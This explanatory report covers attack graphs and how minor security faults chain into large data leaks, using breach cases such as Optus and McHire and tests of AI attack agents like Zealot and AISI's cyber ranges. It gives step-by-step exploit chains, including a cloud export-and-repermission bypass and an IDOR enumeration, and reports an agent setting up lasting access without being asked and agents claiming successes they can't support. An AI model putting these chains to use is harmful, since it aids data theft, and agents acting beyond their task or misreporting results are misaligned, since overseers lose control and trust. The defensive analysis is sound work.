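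No step involves a forged token or a guessed password. Every token is genuine, and both systems behave as somebody built or configured them.

### When attackers lose an ability

A token may stop working during an 11-hour copy. The monotonicity assumption doesn't account for this, so a graph can contain a path that an attacker couldn't follow to the end, or couldn't follow for long enough to take all the data.

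Ammann and colleagues examined some exceptions to the assumption that an attacker never loses anything by attacking. In one, the attack crashes the login service it exploits, but it also gives the attacker full control of the machine, so they can usually restart the service. In another, the attack uses up a network port on an intermediate machine, but a clever attacker can often switch the port back and forth between two attacks. Their laboratory had spent more than a year describing attacks from training courses for penetration testers, and hadn't found one in which the assumption was less plausible than in cases like these.

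That is reasonable support for the company networks of 2002, where attackers usually aimed to control a machine. Web services add cases that Ammann and colleagues didn't discuss, such as expiring tokens and account lockouts.

Token expiry makes little difference if the attacker can log in again. If each token lasts an hour, the outsider at the appointment service would need 12 tokens for the faster copy and 556 for the slower one, but a program can request a new token whenever the old one expires. An analyst can account for this by recording the lasting ability, "can obtain a token", instead of the token itself.

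If the thief can't renew the stolen token, however, the theft can last only an hour. At 50 requests a second, the thief could copy 180,000 documents in that time, or 9% of the store. The graph would still correctly show a path to the documents, but it wouldn't show that the path closes after an hour.

Lockouts also limit how often an attacker can use a link. Suppose the appointment service blocks any account that opens more than 1,000 documents. The outsider would then need 2,000 accounts to copy everything. Opening that many is easy if registration takes only an email address, but much harder if each account needs a separate phone number. A graph that records only "can open an account" does not show this difference.

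The model by Ammann and colleagues fails most clearly on detection. They acknowledge that using an exploit may get the attacker caught, but they don't model this. Sheyner's slower method includes detection because it tracks the state of the whole network, including whether an alarm has gone off. At the appointment service, an attacker who copies 50 documents a second may stand out in the traffic. Copying one document a second would take more than three weeks, which gives the company longer to notice.

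Defenders also change their networks, so Enoch and colleagues describe later models that draw a separate graph, or snapshot, for each moment. A newly connected machine or a changed firewall setting appears in the next snapshot. These models can miss a change between two snapshots, such as a test server opened for an afternoon. Another version merges the snapshots into one graph, which covers more of the possible attacks but is larger and harder to analyse.

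A change missing from the graph can hide a real path. Ignoring an attacker's losses can't, because it can only make the attacker look more capable than they are. If an up-to-date graph contains no path to the documents, none exists among the links that somebody entered. If it does contain a path, a person still has to check whether an attacker could complete it. For a defender, a false path is usually better than a missed one, although too many impossible paths would create the same fatigue as false alerts about buckets.

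### Breaking the path and restoring it

Together, the four faults at the appointment service let an outsider take two million patient documents. If only one of them existed, the outsider would get none except by chance, for instance if a patient forwarded a link. There is no sensible way to divide the two million among the faults. As the service stands, fixing the numbering, the missing check or the storage alone would protect all the documents, so an analyst who credited each fault with the harm that its repair prevents would count six million, three times as many as the company has.

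The AND conditions also help the defender, because removing any one precondition of a step is enough to stop it. If the document service compared the patient on the token with the patient on the record, the outsider would still have a valid token, a list of numbers and the schema, but the service would refuse the request and this particular path would end.

A link is necessary only if every route to the goal uses it. In the network that Ammann and colleagues analysed, all three chains end with the same bug, which gives an ordinary account on the database server full control of that machine, so fixing it stops all three. Another bug, in the login service of a neighbouring machine, appears only in the one chain that avoids the alarm. Fixing it helps the defender, because the two remaining chains both set off the alarm, but it doesn't make the database safe. Sheyner and colleagues got the same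 result when they removed that attack from their model.

Fixing one weakness may not block an attack if the attacker can get the same information another way. At the appointment service, an outsider needs to know the form of the request, and can learn it from the schema or by studying the requests that the company's own app makes. Taking the schema offline would therefore achieve little, because anyone can still study the app.

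A path can reopen while the repair is still in place, because the company may not see other routes when it makes the repair. Suppose it replaces the sequential numbers with random identifiers, and the outsider can no longer list the documents. A year later, a developer adds a calendar for receptionists, and the server's reply includes the document identifier for each appointment. If patients can call the same endpoint, they can collect the identifiers there. Or suppose the company adds the missing check to the current document service but forgets that an older version, which lacks the check, is still online.

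Defenders can test for some of these surprises in advance. Ou and colleagues used MulVAL to add imaginary bugs to a network and check whether any of them would open a forbidden path. With 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, testing each possible bug alone took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. A company could test its repairs the same way, for example by checking whether its documents would stay safe if the new identifiers leaked. The test covers only the routes that somebody has described to the program, so it would miss an old document service that nobody remembers.

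### MITRE's chains and composites

The chains in MITRE's catalogue of weakness types are narrower than a path through several systems. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* describes the weaknesses in them as closely linked "within software". MITRE calls the first weakness "primary" and the one it leads to "resultant". Some of the faults behind exposed APIs form such chains. For example, the lack of a custom error page can lead to overly detailed error messages.

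MITRE also defines a composite, a combination of weaknesses that can be exploited only when all of them are present at the same time. In one example, a program writes to a file with a predictable name, in a folder where other users have too many permissions. It also leaves a short gap between checking the file and opening it. During that gap, another user can replace the file with a pointer to a different one, which the program then changes by mistake. Removing any one of the weaknesses can prevent this.

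Very few combinations of weaknesses have their own entries in MITRE's catalogue. Its *CWE VIEW* of composites contains 4 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses, and only three chains are common enough to have their own numbers. MITRE records many other pairs in which one weakness can lead to another, but not as separate entries.

The appointment service doesn't fit the definition of a composite or a chain well. It resembles a composite because the faults have to be present together, and a chain because the attacker uses them in order. But in a MITRE chain, one error in the program leads to the next. Here, numbering documents in order doesn't cause the document service to skip its check, and the missing check doesn't affect the storage settings. The faults are independent until an attacker uses a number from one place and a token from another to get a link, then uses that link to access the storage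 system.

The outsider needs to open an account, which the company deliberately lets anyone do. This step isn't a weakness, so there is no reason to list it in a catalogue of weaknesses, but an attack graph can include it as an ordinary fact.

The catalogue is therefore little help in finding this path. For predictable identifiers, the only follow-on weakness in MITRE's list of chains is session fixation, in which an attacker gets a victim to log in under a session identifier the attacker already knows. The list doesn't connect predictable identifiers to a missing authorization check, and by MITRE's definition of a chain it shouldn't, because neither causes the other. Whether they combine depends on what a company's identifiers refer to and which of its services accept them.

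MITRE points out that two scanners may correctly report different parts of the same chain, even within one program. A developer can at least compare those two reports against the same code. At the appointment service, however, separate teams might manage the database that assigns the numbers, the document service, and the storage. Each team would receive a correct report about its own fault, but none of the reports would mention the two million documents.

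## Large leaks that people found through simple weaknesses

Five cases from 2019 to 2026 show how much harm weaknesses like these could do when people, rather than AI agents, searched for them. Some of the most famous cases don't fit the popular claim that minor faults add up to large leaks.

Whether a leak came from a chain of minor faults depends on how much damage the worst fault could have done without the others. In some cases, one missing check accounted for nearly all the damage. In others, one fault was serious on its own, but the intruder needed another fault to reach it or used further faults to get more out of it. The claim that minor faults combined to cause a large leak holds in full only if a competent tester who saw any one of them alone would have had no reason to treat it as urgent.

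### One missing check

First American is the second-largest title insurer in the United States. Title insurers protect property buyers and lenders against disputes over ownership, and they collect tax records, bank details and Social Security numbers in the process. First American kept such documents in an application called EaglePro. Anyone who had a link to one document could open it without logging in, and could also get at other people's documents. The journalist Brian Krebs made this public in May 2019. The application left 885 million documents open to outsiders, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though outsiders may have taken far fewer.

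This leak hardly involved a chain of weaknesses. An outsider needed one genuine link, which must have been enough to find or work out others. No check then stopped the outsider from opening the documents. That missing check caused the leak, although predictable links would have made the search easier.

First American found the flaw as early as 2018 and didn't correct it, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with title insurance company for $1 million* (2023), a law firm's summary of the settlement. Senior managers learned of it only in May 2019, shortly before Krebs's article. The New York Department of Financial Services (2020) brought charges under its cybersecurity rules, and First American agreed in November 2023 to pay $1 million. The regulator concluded that the company had failed to maintain and carry out an effective security policy. Hunton's *New York Department of Financial Services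 Reaches $1 Million Settlement* adds that, according to the regulator, the company took several months to investigate or report a flaw it already knew about.

The Optus case looks more like a chain at first. Between 17 and 20 September 2022, someone copied the records of about 9.5 million current and former customers of Optus, an Australian telecoms company. Clark (2024), in *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach*, puts this number at roughly 36% of the country's population. The records included passport, driving licence or similar details for about 2.5 million of these customers, and the records of some 10,200 people appeared on the dark web.

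The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecoms regulator, gave its account of the Optus breach in a court filing. Optus had an API that let customers retrieve their own data after logging in, and it could be reached through two web domains. In September 2018, a coding error made an access control on both domains ineffective. By June 2020, both were on the public internet with the error still in place. Optus noticed the error in August 2021 and fixed it on the main domain, but not on the second, which was unused. *Optus breach occurred due to a coding error alleges ACMA* lists three chances that ACMA thinks the company missed: when it released the faulty code, when it put the domains on the internet, and when it repaired only one of them.

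As with the forgotten document service in the appointment example, the flaw remained on a forgotten domain after Optus fixed it on the main one. But the main domain had the same flaw for about 14 months, and during that time an attacker wouldn't have needed the forgotten domain. If ACMA is right, one broken check was enough to expose the data in this case too.

The first press reports described an API with no authentication, which Optus denied. iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* reports that, according to ACMA, controls existed but a code change let the attacker bypass one of them. A scan for endpoints that never had a login might therefore have missed this one.

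ACMA and Optus disagree about how skilled the attacker was. Mi3's *Optus failed to protect customers, ACMA court documents reveal* (2024) quotes the regulator's description of the attack as "a simple process of trial and error". Optus describes a determined criminal who imitated normal customer activity and switched between tens of thousands of internet addresses. Both could be true, since finding the weakness and copying the data unnoticed are different tasks. If each request returned one record, copying 9.5 million in four days took about 27 requests a second. Spread over 20,000 addresses, that is fewer than 500 requests from each over the four days, which would be hard to notice if the company counted requests by address.

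No court has ruled on any of this. ACMA's lawsuit against Optus covers 3.6 million active customers. In a separate case, the privacy regulator alleges that Optus failed to take reasonable steps to protect all 9.5 million people from October 2019 onwards (OAIC, *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*). Optus has confirmed the coding error but said it would defend ACMA's case. A first trial is due to start on 7 June 2027 (Sinha, 2025, *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach to be heard*). The privacy case was still pending in June 2026.

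### One serious fault and a way to reach it

McHire is a website where a chatbot called Olivia screens job applicants for McDonald's. Paradox.ai built it, and about 90% of the chain's US franchises reportedly use it. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, found a way to read the data from 64 million applications.

Restaurant owners had to log in through McDonald's own system, but SecurityWeek reports that a separate sign-in page for Paradox.ai's staff accepted "123456" as both the username and the password. Logging in there made Carroll and Curry administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for a job at it, looked at how the site fetched their application, and slightly changed the application's identifier. The server then returned someone else's application. The records included names, home addresses, phone numbers and personality tests. Claremont Graduate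 University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025) reports that the whole process took about 30 minutes.

By itself, the password gave the researchers access only to a pretend restaurant. They could reach real applicants' data because an object-level check was missing, and a stronger password would not have fixed that. Presumably any franchise manager with a genuine account could have made the same request. The password opened this serious internal flaw to the whole internet. It also got most of the attention. Krebs on Security (2025) attributes the exposure of all 64 million records to it, and ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald's Job Applications at Risk* calls it the primary cause.

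Paradox.ai had not used the test account since 2019, so the password may have worked for up to six years. The missing check may be more recent. The companies fixed the problem on the day they learned of it, and McDonald's said the researchers had viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. These details come from the researchers and the companies, not from a regulator's investigation. Paradox.ai said the lapse was isolated and didn't affect its other customers, but Krebs on Security questioned this because the company had recently had other breaches involving employees in Vietnam.

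In 2019, a former employee of Amazon Web Services, which hosted data for the bank Capital One, obtained the bank's information on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The former employee got in through a misconfigured web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a website, according to Banking Dive. The data came from credit card applications filed between 2005 and 2019 and included credit scores, balances and payment histories.

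A firewall doesn't need access to 14 years of card applications. If an outsider reached them through a fault in the firewall, somebody must also have given the firewall, or something behind it, more access than its job required. This excess access would have looked harmless to anyone who assumed that outsiders couldn't control the firewall. The firewall fault was serious by itself because it let an outsider past the bank's outer defence, but the excess access determined how much the outsider could take.

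The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million because the bank failed to assess the risks properly before it moved major systems to the public cloud and was slow to correct the problems (OCC, 2020). Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) dates the failure to assess risks to 2015, four years before the theft. The bank's own auditors had found some of the weaknesses. According to The National Law Review's *Capital One Settles with Bank Regulator for $80M for Data Breach*, the regulator faulted the board for not holding managers to account when the auditors found weaknesses.

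### From a debug page to a whole workforce

The longest chain of the five comes from a 2026 test by the consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs). Its staff looked at an AI assistant that a large, unnamed organisation had put online, after reading that an AI agent had broken into a similar one at McKinsey. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, give the links in order:

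1. The code of the assistant's public web page contained the address of the server behind it. This is common and often unavoidable.
2. That server was running in debug mode, a setting meant for developers. When a request caused an error, the server replied with a detailed report that listed every endpoint and included the administrator's username and password.
3. The administrator's control panel was on the public internet and asked for nothing beyond that password. From the panel, the team could read every conversation and uploaded file, and could change how the assistant behaved.
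4. The panel also displayed users' login tokens in readable form. Microsoft's identity service had issued them for the organisation's wider systems, and they still worked.
5. One token's scope covered the profile of everyone in the organisation, not just its owner's. The organisation had millions of accounts, belonging to current and former employees.

The team confirmed the last step with a single sample request, then reported the faults, and the organisation fixed them. Rehme and colleagues stress that every weakness was well known and that no step took real skill. They also never had to trick the AI model.

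Detailed error messages usually get a low severity rating, but this one was obviously serious because it contained an administrator's password. The password was also on Wikipedia's list of the most common passwords. Switching off debug mode would have removed one way into the control panel, but anyone who found the panel could still have guessed the password.

The later steps come closest to the popular claim. Control of the panel gave the team a chat service and whatever its users had typed or uploaded, which was already serious. The team could then reach the whole workforce because the service stored tokens in readable form and those tokens granted too much access. A tester might reasonably have rated either fault as modest, since only administrators could see the tokens and the excess access mattered only if a token leaked.

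### Few leaks consist only of minor faults

None of the five cases strictly fits the claim that minor faults alone can combine into a large leak. First American's leak resulted from one failed check, as did Optus's, according to ACMA. The other three cases each had at least one fault that needed urgent repair regardless of the others. The smaller faults either let outsiders reach the serious one, as at McHire, or multiplied the amount of data it exposed, as in the SRLabs test.

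Five cases are too few to show that chains of purely minor faults are rare, and these five are famous partly because they were easy to explain. A password of "123456" is more likely to make headlines than four minor settings that together expose data. People who search for flaws also tend to follow the most promising one, and they can stop once it works. They are most likely to abandon chains in which no single link looks promising, so the public record probably understates how common those chains are.

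Hindsight also affects how we classify these faults. First American's missing check was clearly serious now that the 885 million figure is known. But the company's staff found the same flaw in 2018 and left it in place, which suggests that nobody with the power to fix it thought it urgent. OWASP rates the technical impact of a missing object-level check as only moderate. Several of these faults were not minor but could have been classed that way under the ratings organisations use.

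### More targets than attackers

Such leaks happened less often than one might expect, given that the weaknesses were easy to exploit and stayed open for years. Optus's second domain was open for more than two years before the theft, and the McHire test account sat unused for about six years. The McHire researchers needed about half an hour once they started, so it seems that for most of that time nobody with the right skills had looked. Somebody may have used these openings earlier without anyone noticing, however, so the gaps are only a rough guide to how long discovery took.

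Looking for these weaknesses took more than running a scanner. Someone at SRLabs had to notice an ordinary web address in a page's code, decide to try it, recognise what the error report contained and think of trying the password elsewhere. Each step takes an expert a few minutes, but there are few such experts, and each can work on only one company at a time.

Attackers could be short of time even when they already had a way in. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) recounts the 2016 theft from the taxi company Uber. Two criminals with a large collection of leaked usernames and passwords paid a programmer to write a script to find which ones opened private code stores on GitHub, where companies keep their software. More than 100,000 of the logins worked. The pair listed the organisations they could now get into and sorted them in a spreadsheet by how popular their websites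 were, which put Uber at the top.

They used the credentials for Uber and one other set before the police caught them, leaving more than 99.99% of the working credentials unused. They might have used more if they had stayed free, but even at one company a day, 100,000 sets of credentials would have taken them more than 270 years.

Sanabria concludes that ordinary companies were protected because there were too few criminals to pursue every target. The script had automated the search for a first link, so testing another password took almost no effort. But a person still had to take the time to read a stranger's code, spot something useful in it and work out where it led. The criminals spent that time on the best-known companies and left alone those further down the spreadsheet, whose passwords had leaked just as Uber's had.

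## How an AI agent searches for a chain

The Uber thieves didn't use most of their working logins because reading each company's code took too long. AI agents can now do that reading. They search for a chain by repeating a short loop.

An agent first examines what it can see, such as a web page, an error message or a list of files. It records any new fact or ability and considers what that makes possible. Then it tries the most promising option and revises its plan based on the result. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) describes expert human testers working in much the same way. They choose a task, carry it out, update their record of what they know and control, and repeat until they reach the goal or run out of time.

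At the hypothetical appointment service, an agent would record the token, the document numbers and the request format as it found them. If the service refused a request for somebody else's document, the agent would note the refusal and look for another place that accepted the same document numbers, such as an older version of the service.

MulVAL and similar programs receive a description of the network before they start. An agent begins with hardly any of that information and has to find each fact by reading or trying something, so it builds the attack graph while searching it.

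### Why the search is feasible

Suppose a scanner reports 500 findings across a company's systems, and an attacker wants to know which three of them form a chain. The order matters, so the number of candidates is

500 × 499 × 498 = 124,251,000.

Testing every candidate at one per second would take almost four years. For chains of six links, there are about 1.5 × 10^16 candidates, which is too many to test.

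Preconditions rule out nearly all of these. Suppose each finding supplies what is needed to use three others. Then only 500 × 3 × 3 = 4,500 ordered triples fit together, or about one in 27,600. If an outsider can use only ten of the findings at the start, 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 triples remain, and chains of six links have 10 × 3^5 = 2,430 candidates. The three and the ten are invented, and the calculation ignores links that need two preconditions at once. But the reduction is large in any network where most findings are unrelated.

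A program that already knew every precondition and effect could use the round-by-round procedure described earlier instead of testing triples. But a list of 500 findings doesn't include the preconditions and effects. A scanner may report "detailed error messages" on one server and "login page open to the internet" on another. Somebody still has to discover that the error message contains a password and that the login page accepts it.

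### Compared with scanners and people

A scanner checks systems against patterns that somebody wrote in advance. A language model can also use what it has learned about how people build and name things. It can infer from documentation that "patient reference" in one system is probably the same number as "document owner" in another, or guess from a token's contents which other services might accept it. In a test described below, an agent picked out one dataset without needing a prewritten rule, because the dataset's label included the word "production", which usually means real data.

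The agent can also use what it learns in one system on the next. A company might scan its code with one product, its cloud storage with another and its websites with a third, each reporting only on its own area. An agent with general tools can find a number in the cloud storage and try it on a website.

A human expert could routinely do all this, but an agent can persist for longer, costs less and can work on many targets at once. Successful attacks by Incalmo, a research system for attacking networks, took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each in model use. At those upper limits, investigating all 100,000 of the Uber thieves' logins would cost $1.5 million. A thousand agents working at once would finish in less than four days, while an expert investigating one company a day would need more than 270 years. These estimates are only rough, because Incalmo was tested on simulated networks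 with known flaws, and a search that finds nothing may cost more than one that succeeds. A thief would also save money by having the agents skim each code store first and drop the unpromising ones.

Parallel work also makes an unreliable agent more useful. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

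An attacker needs only one success, though on a live system the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

An attacker can also pay for more computing so that an agent can search for longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks with different amounts of computing. Performance rose log-linearly, meaning each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau.

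### Keeping track over a long search

In 2017, attackers used a known software flaw to get into two web servers at the credit-reporting company Equifax. On one of them, they found passwords stored as plain text, which they used to reach the company's database servers and copy data from 48 databases. Singer and colleagues use this case to show why testing a whole network matters. The case also shows why an agent has to remember the passwords it finds, since one may become useful only hours later, on a machine the agent hadn't discovered when it found the password.

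A language model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Early agents kept everything in it, including their instructions, every command and every reply. One of the best known was PentestGPT (2024), which suggested commands for a person to carry out. According to dos Santos, the PentestGPT paper reported that models lost track of the work over long sessions. Models also use long texts unevenly and can overlook a fact buried in the middle, so an agent can fail to use a password that is already in its history.

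Singer and colleagues tried PentestGPT and three automated systems on ten simulated networks. Only one, a model given instructions written with an expert's help, copied any data, and it got only part of the data in two networks. That system completed between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. The systems' histories grew too long. They also spent time on tasks unrelated to the goal, got commands wrong and used unreliable methods to keep control of machines they had entered.

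Incalmo was designed to address all four problems. Its language model plans the attack by choosing general tasks, such as examining a machine, and specialised programs carry them out. Separate services store the state of the network, a list of the machines the agent controls and an attack graph, which the model queries as needed. A password therefore remains available even if the model fails to recall the earlier reply that contained it.

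Incalmo obtained at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of the 40 test networks, which had 22 to 50 machines each. Its best competitor, using the same model, did so in 3. Incalmo also succeeded in most networks when it used smaller, cheaper models, and Singer and colleagues conclude that its design mattered more than the size of the model. However, their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because Incalmo also handled the detailed commands for the model.

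ChainGraph, which dos Santos published in October 2026, changes only the agent's memory, by connecting an ordinary coding agent to a graph database. After each action, the agent adds any new finding to the graph, along with what the finding requires and provides. It then queries the database for what it can do next and whether a path to the goal now exists. The agent reads the short answer instead of rereading its whole history.

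ChainGraph keeps the raw evidence in separate files, each with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, so a person can check every link in a proposed chain against what the agent saw. Only confirmed findings count towards a path, because agents sometimes claim successes they can't support. Of the ten findings in dos Santos's example, eight were confirmed, one awaited review and one had been rejected. ChainGraph also scores findings by the paths they open.

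Dos Santos argues that the common objection that AI can't chain attacks is about how the agent stores what it knows: "a context window can't hold a chain". In the example, the database returned a seven-step path from a medium-severity finding to control of the whole network. The answer was about 54 word pieces long (the short words or parts of words that models read and write), compared with about 3,500 for the full record, a saving of roughly 98% for one question.

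Dos Santos admits that these figures come from single runs on one synthetic network. He also acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that he wrote the graph by hand, so the example can't show how reliably a model would build one from raw results. He had already done the hard part, recognising that one finding provided what another required, before the database searched for a path. Programs have been able to find paths in a finished attack graph since the 1990s. The example is also too small to demonstrate the problem it is meant to solve, because current models can easily read 3,500 word pieces at once.

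Some evidence suggests that storage isn't the only obstacle. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI's original tests of a 32-step attack used a standard agent that worked in a loop and condensed its history when it grew too long. Newer models have got much further in that attack than older ones, and a better model alone shouldn't have made so much difference if the agent lacked only storage. It seems more likely that external memory and better models partly substitute for each other, so stronger models need less help than weaker ones to keep track.

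AISI's tests can't show whether a model fails because it lacks the technical skill for an attack or because it can't keep a long plan going, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is meant to measure planning more directly, using complete scenarios that specify the preconditions of every step. Irregular found that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's results still suggest such a gap. It solved 20 of Irregular's 22 separate challenges at least once, but its average success rate on the scenarios was 59%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since solving a task once is easier than solving it reliably.

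### A test in a rented cloud

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system called Zealot to test whether agents could carry out a complete attack on cloud services. The attack it tested is similar to the chains of misconfigurations discussed here. The team set up an isolated environment on Google's cloud, planted faults in it and gave Zealot one instruction, to copy sensitive data out of a database service. Zealot started on a machine inside the environment.

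In Zealot, a supervisor agent directed three specialists, which dealt with networks, web applications and cloud accounts. Zealot also kept its memory outside the conversation, in a shared record of the services, machines, credentials and data it had found. Only the supervisor could see the whole record, and each specialist received just its next instruction. Unit 42 found this more reliable than passing along a growing message history. When the team tried agents without central control, the agents duplicated or interfered with one another's work.

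The network specialist found a second network connected to the first, with a web application running on it. The application had a fault that let the next specialist obtain a token for the machine's own cloud account. With that token, the cloud specialist could list the datasets, and it chose the one labelled "production". The service denied its request to read the data directly.

But the account had permission to export the dataset to new storage, so the agent made a copy there. It couldn't read the copy either, but the account was also allowed to change permissions on the storage. The agent gave itself access and took the data.

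Someone reviewing only the dataset would have seen a correct refusal. The account's right to export data and its right to change permissions might each have looked reasonable, since programs often need one or the other, but together they let the account get around the refusal. The fix is to give the account only the rights its program needs, and to check what those rights allow together.

Zealot also changed direction when a route looked unpromising. In one case, its first account had few permissions, but the cloud specialist noticed a connection to another network. The supervisor sent the network specialist back to examine that network, where a vulnerable application led to a second account with much broader permissions. An agent following a fixed sequence of stages, with all the mapping at the start, would have missed this route.

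The agents' judgement was less impressive elsewhere. The network specialist would exhaustively examine an address that seemed interesting, even when a person could see at once that it was irrelevant, and people sometimes had to step in to stop it. An agent also gave itself a lasting way back into a machine without being asked. Unit 42 treats this as a sign of creativity, but intruders do it routinely, so the model may have been following a familiar pattern.

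daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack* puts the time from first access to copied data at two to three minutes. That is a second-hand figure for a small environment with faults planted in it. Zealot shows that agents can put together a chain of excess permissions, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed in a company's real cloud, particularly without people to rescue them from dead ends.

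### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has run more systematic tests on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the 32-step attack, on a range named The Last Ones. The attacker's final goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt.

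In December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike The Last Ones, this range had no deliberately planted way in.

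| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
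| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the May results. The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, after the April version had failed to finish it. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones by August, but it never solved Zero Energy. The two ranges differ considerably in difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra's success is a real change.

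AISI also measures progress by the length of the individual cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These tasks are narrower than a full attack, so they provide weaker evidence about chaining than the ranges do.

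In Zero Energy, the models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. Their only guidance was the goal of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected services worked, built or repaired their own tools, and combined what they had learned on different systems. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

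GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

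If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% at the 95% confidence level. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is still too large to attribute to chance.

By December, $168 of model use bought a typical success on a much harder network than the one in the April results. That pays for less than three hours of a professional's time at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used in their comparison. The $168 leaves out the work of the people who set up the test, but that work doesn't have to grow much when they run the same agent against more targets. In the spring, it was reasonable to object that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview, as Bowley (2026) calculated in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* after the April results. The model finished only 3 of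 10 attempts, so an attacker would have had to pay for about three attempts, on average, to get one success.

AISI lists several conditions that made Zero Energy easier than it might have been. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public should get different results from the released models, a point also made in the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zorz reports that the range had automatic protection on its machines but nobody responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off some built-in Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

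A router was also misconfigured by mistake, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the range. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the range's outer edge, a stage AISI had meant them to complete.

### From simulated networks to live ones

These results could overstate what agents can do to a real company. AISI describes the vulnerabilities in its usual ranges as "arranged into sequential attack chains", so there is always a chain to find and persistence helps. Unit 42 also planted the faults in Zealot's environment. A live network may contain no chain, so an agent could follow a promising lead for hours without finding one, and Zealot's habit of studying irrelevant addresses would waste more time there. The Zero Energy result removes much of this objection, because the models found a route that nobody had planted.

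Zero Energy doesn't establish how agents would perform against active defenders. Its agents had 15 hours and didn't have to limit the unusual traffic they generated. In a company with a good security team, somebody might notice that traffic in the first hour and disconnect the machine, which would break the chain however well the agent had planned it. An agent trying to avoid detection would have to work more slowly and run fewer experiments. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests on passive, vulnerable systems may soon become too easy to be informative, and recommends adding active defenders. Many companies have no security team watching around the clock, though, so for them the existing tests may be more realistic than they appear.

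The starting position also differs from that of an outsider, who has to find the first link from the public internet. The Last Ones begins once the attacker has access to the network, and Zealot began on a machine inside the cloud. The leaks that people found suggest that getting in can be easy. At McHire it took the password "123456", and at SRLabs' client it took an address in a web page's code. But not every company has such an opening, and a success rate measured from the inside doesn't account for companies the agent couldn't have entered.

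Other differences make live systems easier to attack. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on its own machines, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment that someone had forgotten to remove. AISI mentions these gaps as limits of the test, and a result from Zero Energy may not carry over to a company that keeps its data in the cloud. But real users choose weak passwords and leave files in the wrong place, and forgotten servers keep faults that the company has repaired elsewhere. Each of these can give an attacker a link that the simulation didn't contain. An attacker would also run into more dead ends on a live system, but needs only one route that works.

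Specialists spent five months building this network to resist attack, and government experts reviewed its design, but the router was still misconfigured by accident. This mistake makes the result weaker evidence of how well the models cope with a properly hardened network, but arguably stronger evidence about ordinary networks, since most companies put far less effort into checking their routers.

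Live systems may also contain the remains of earlier attacks. RAND observed one AI model using the progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. If a company closes the hole an intruder used but overlooks an account the intruder created, the next agent could start with the later links of the chain already in place.

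## Chains that AI agents built against live systems

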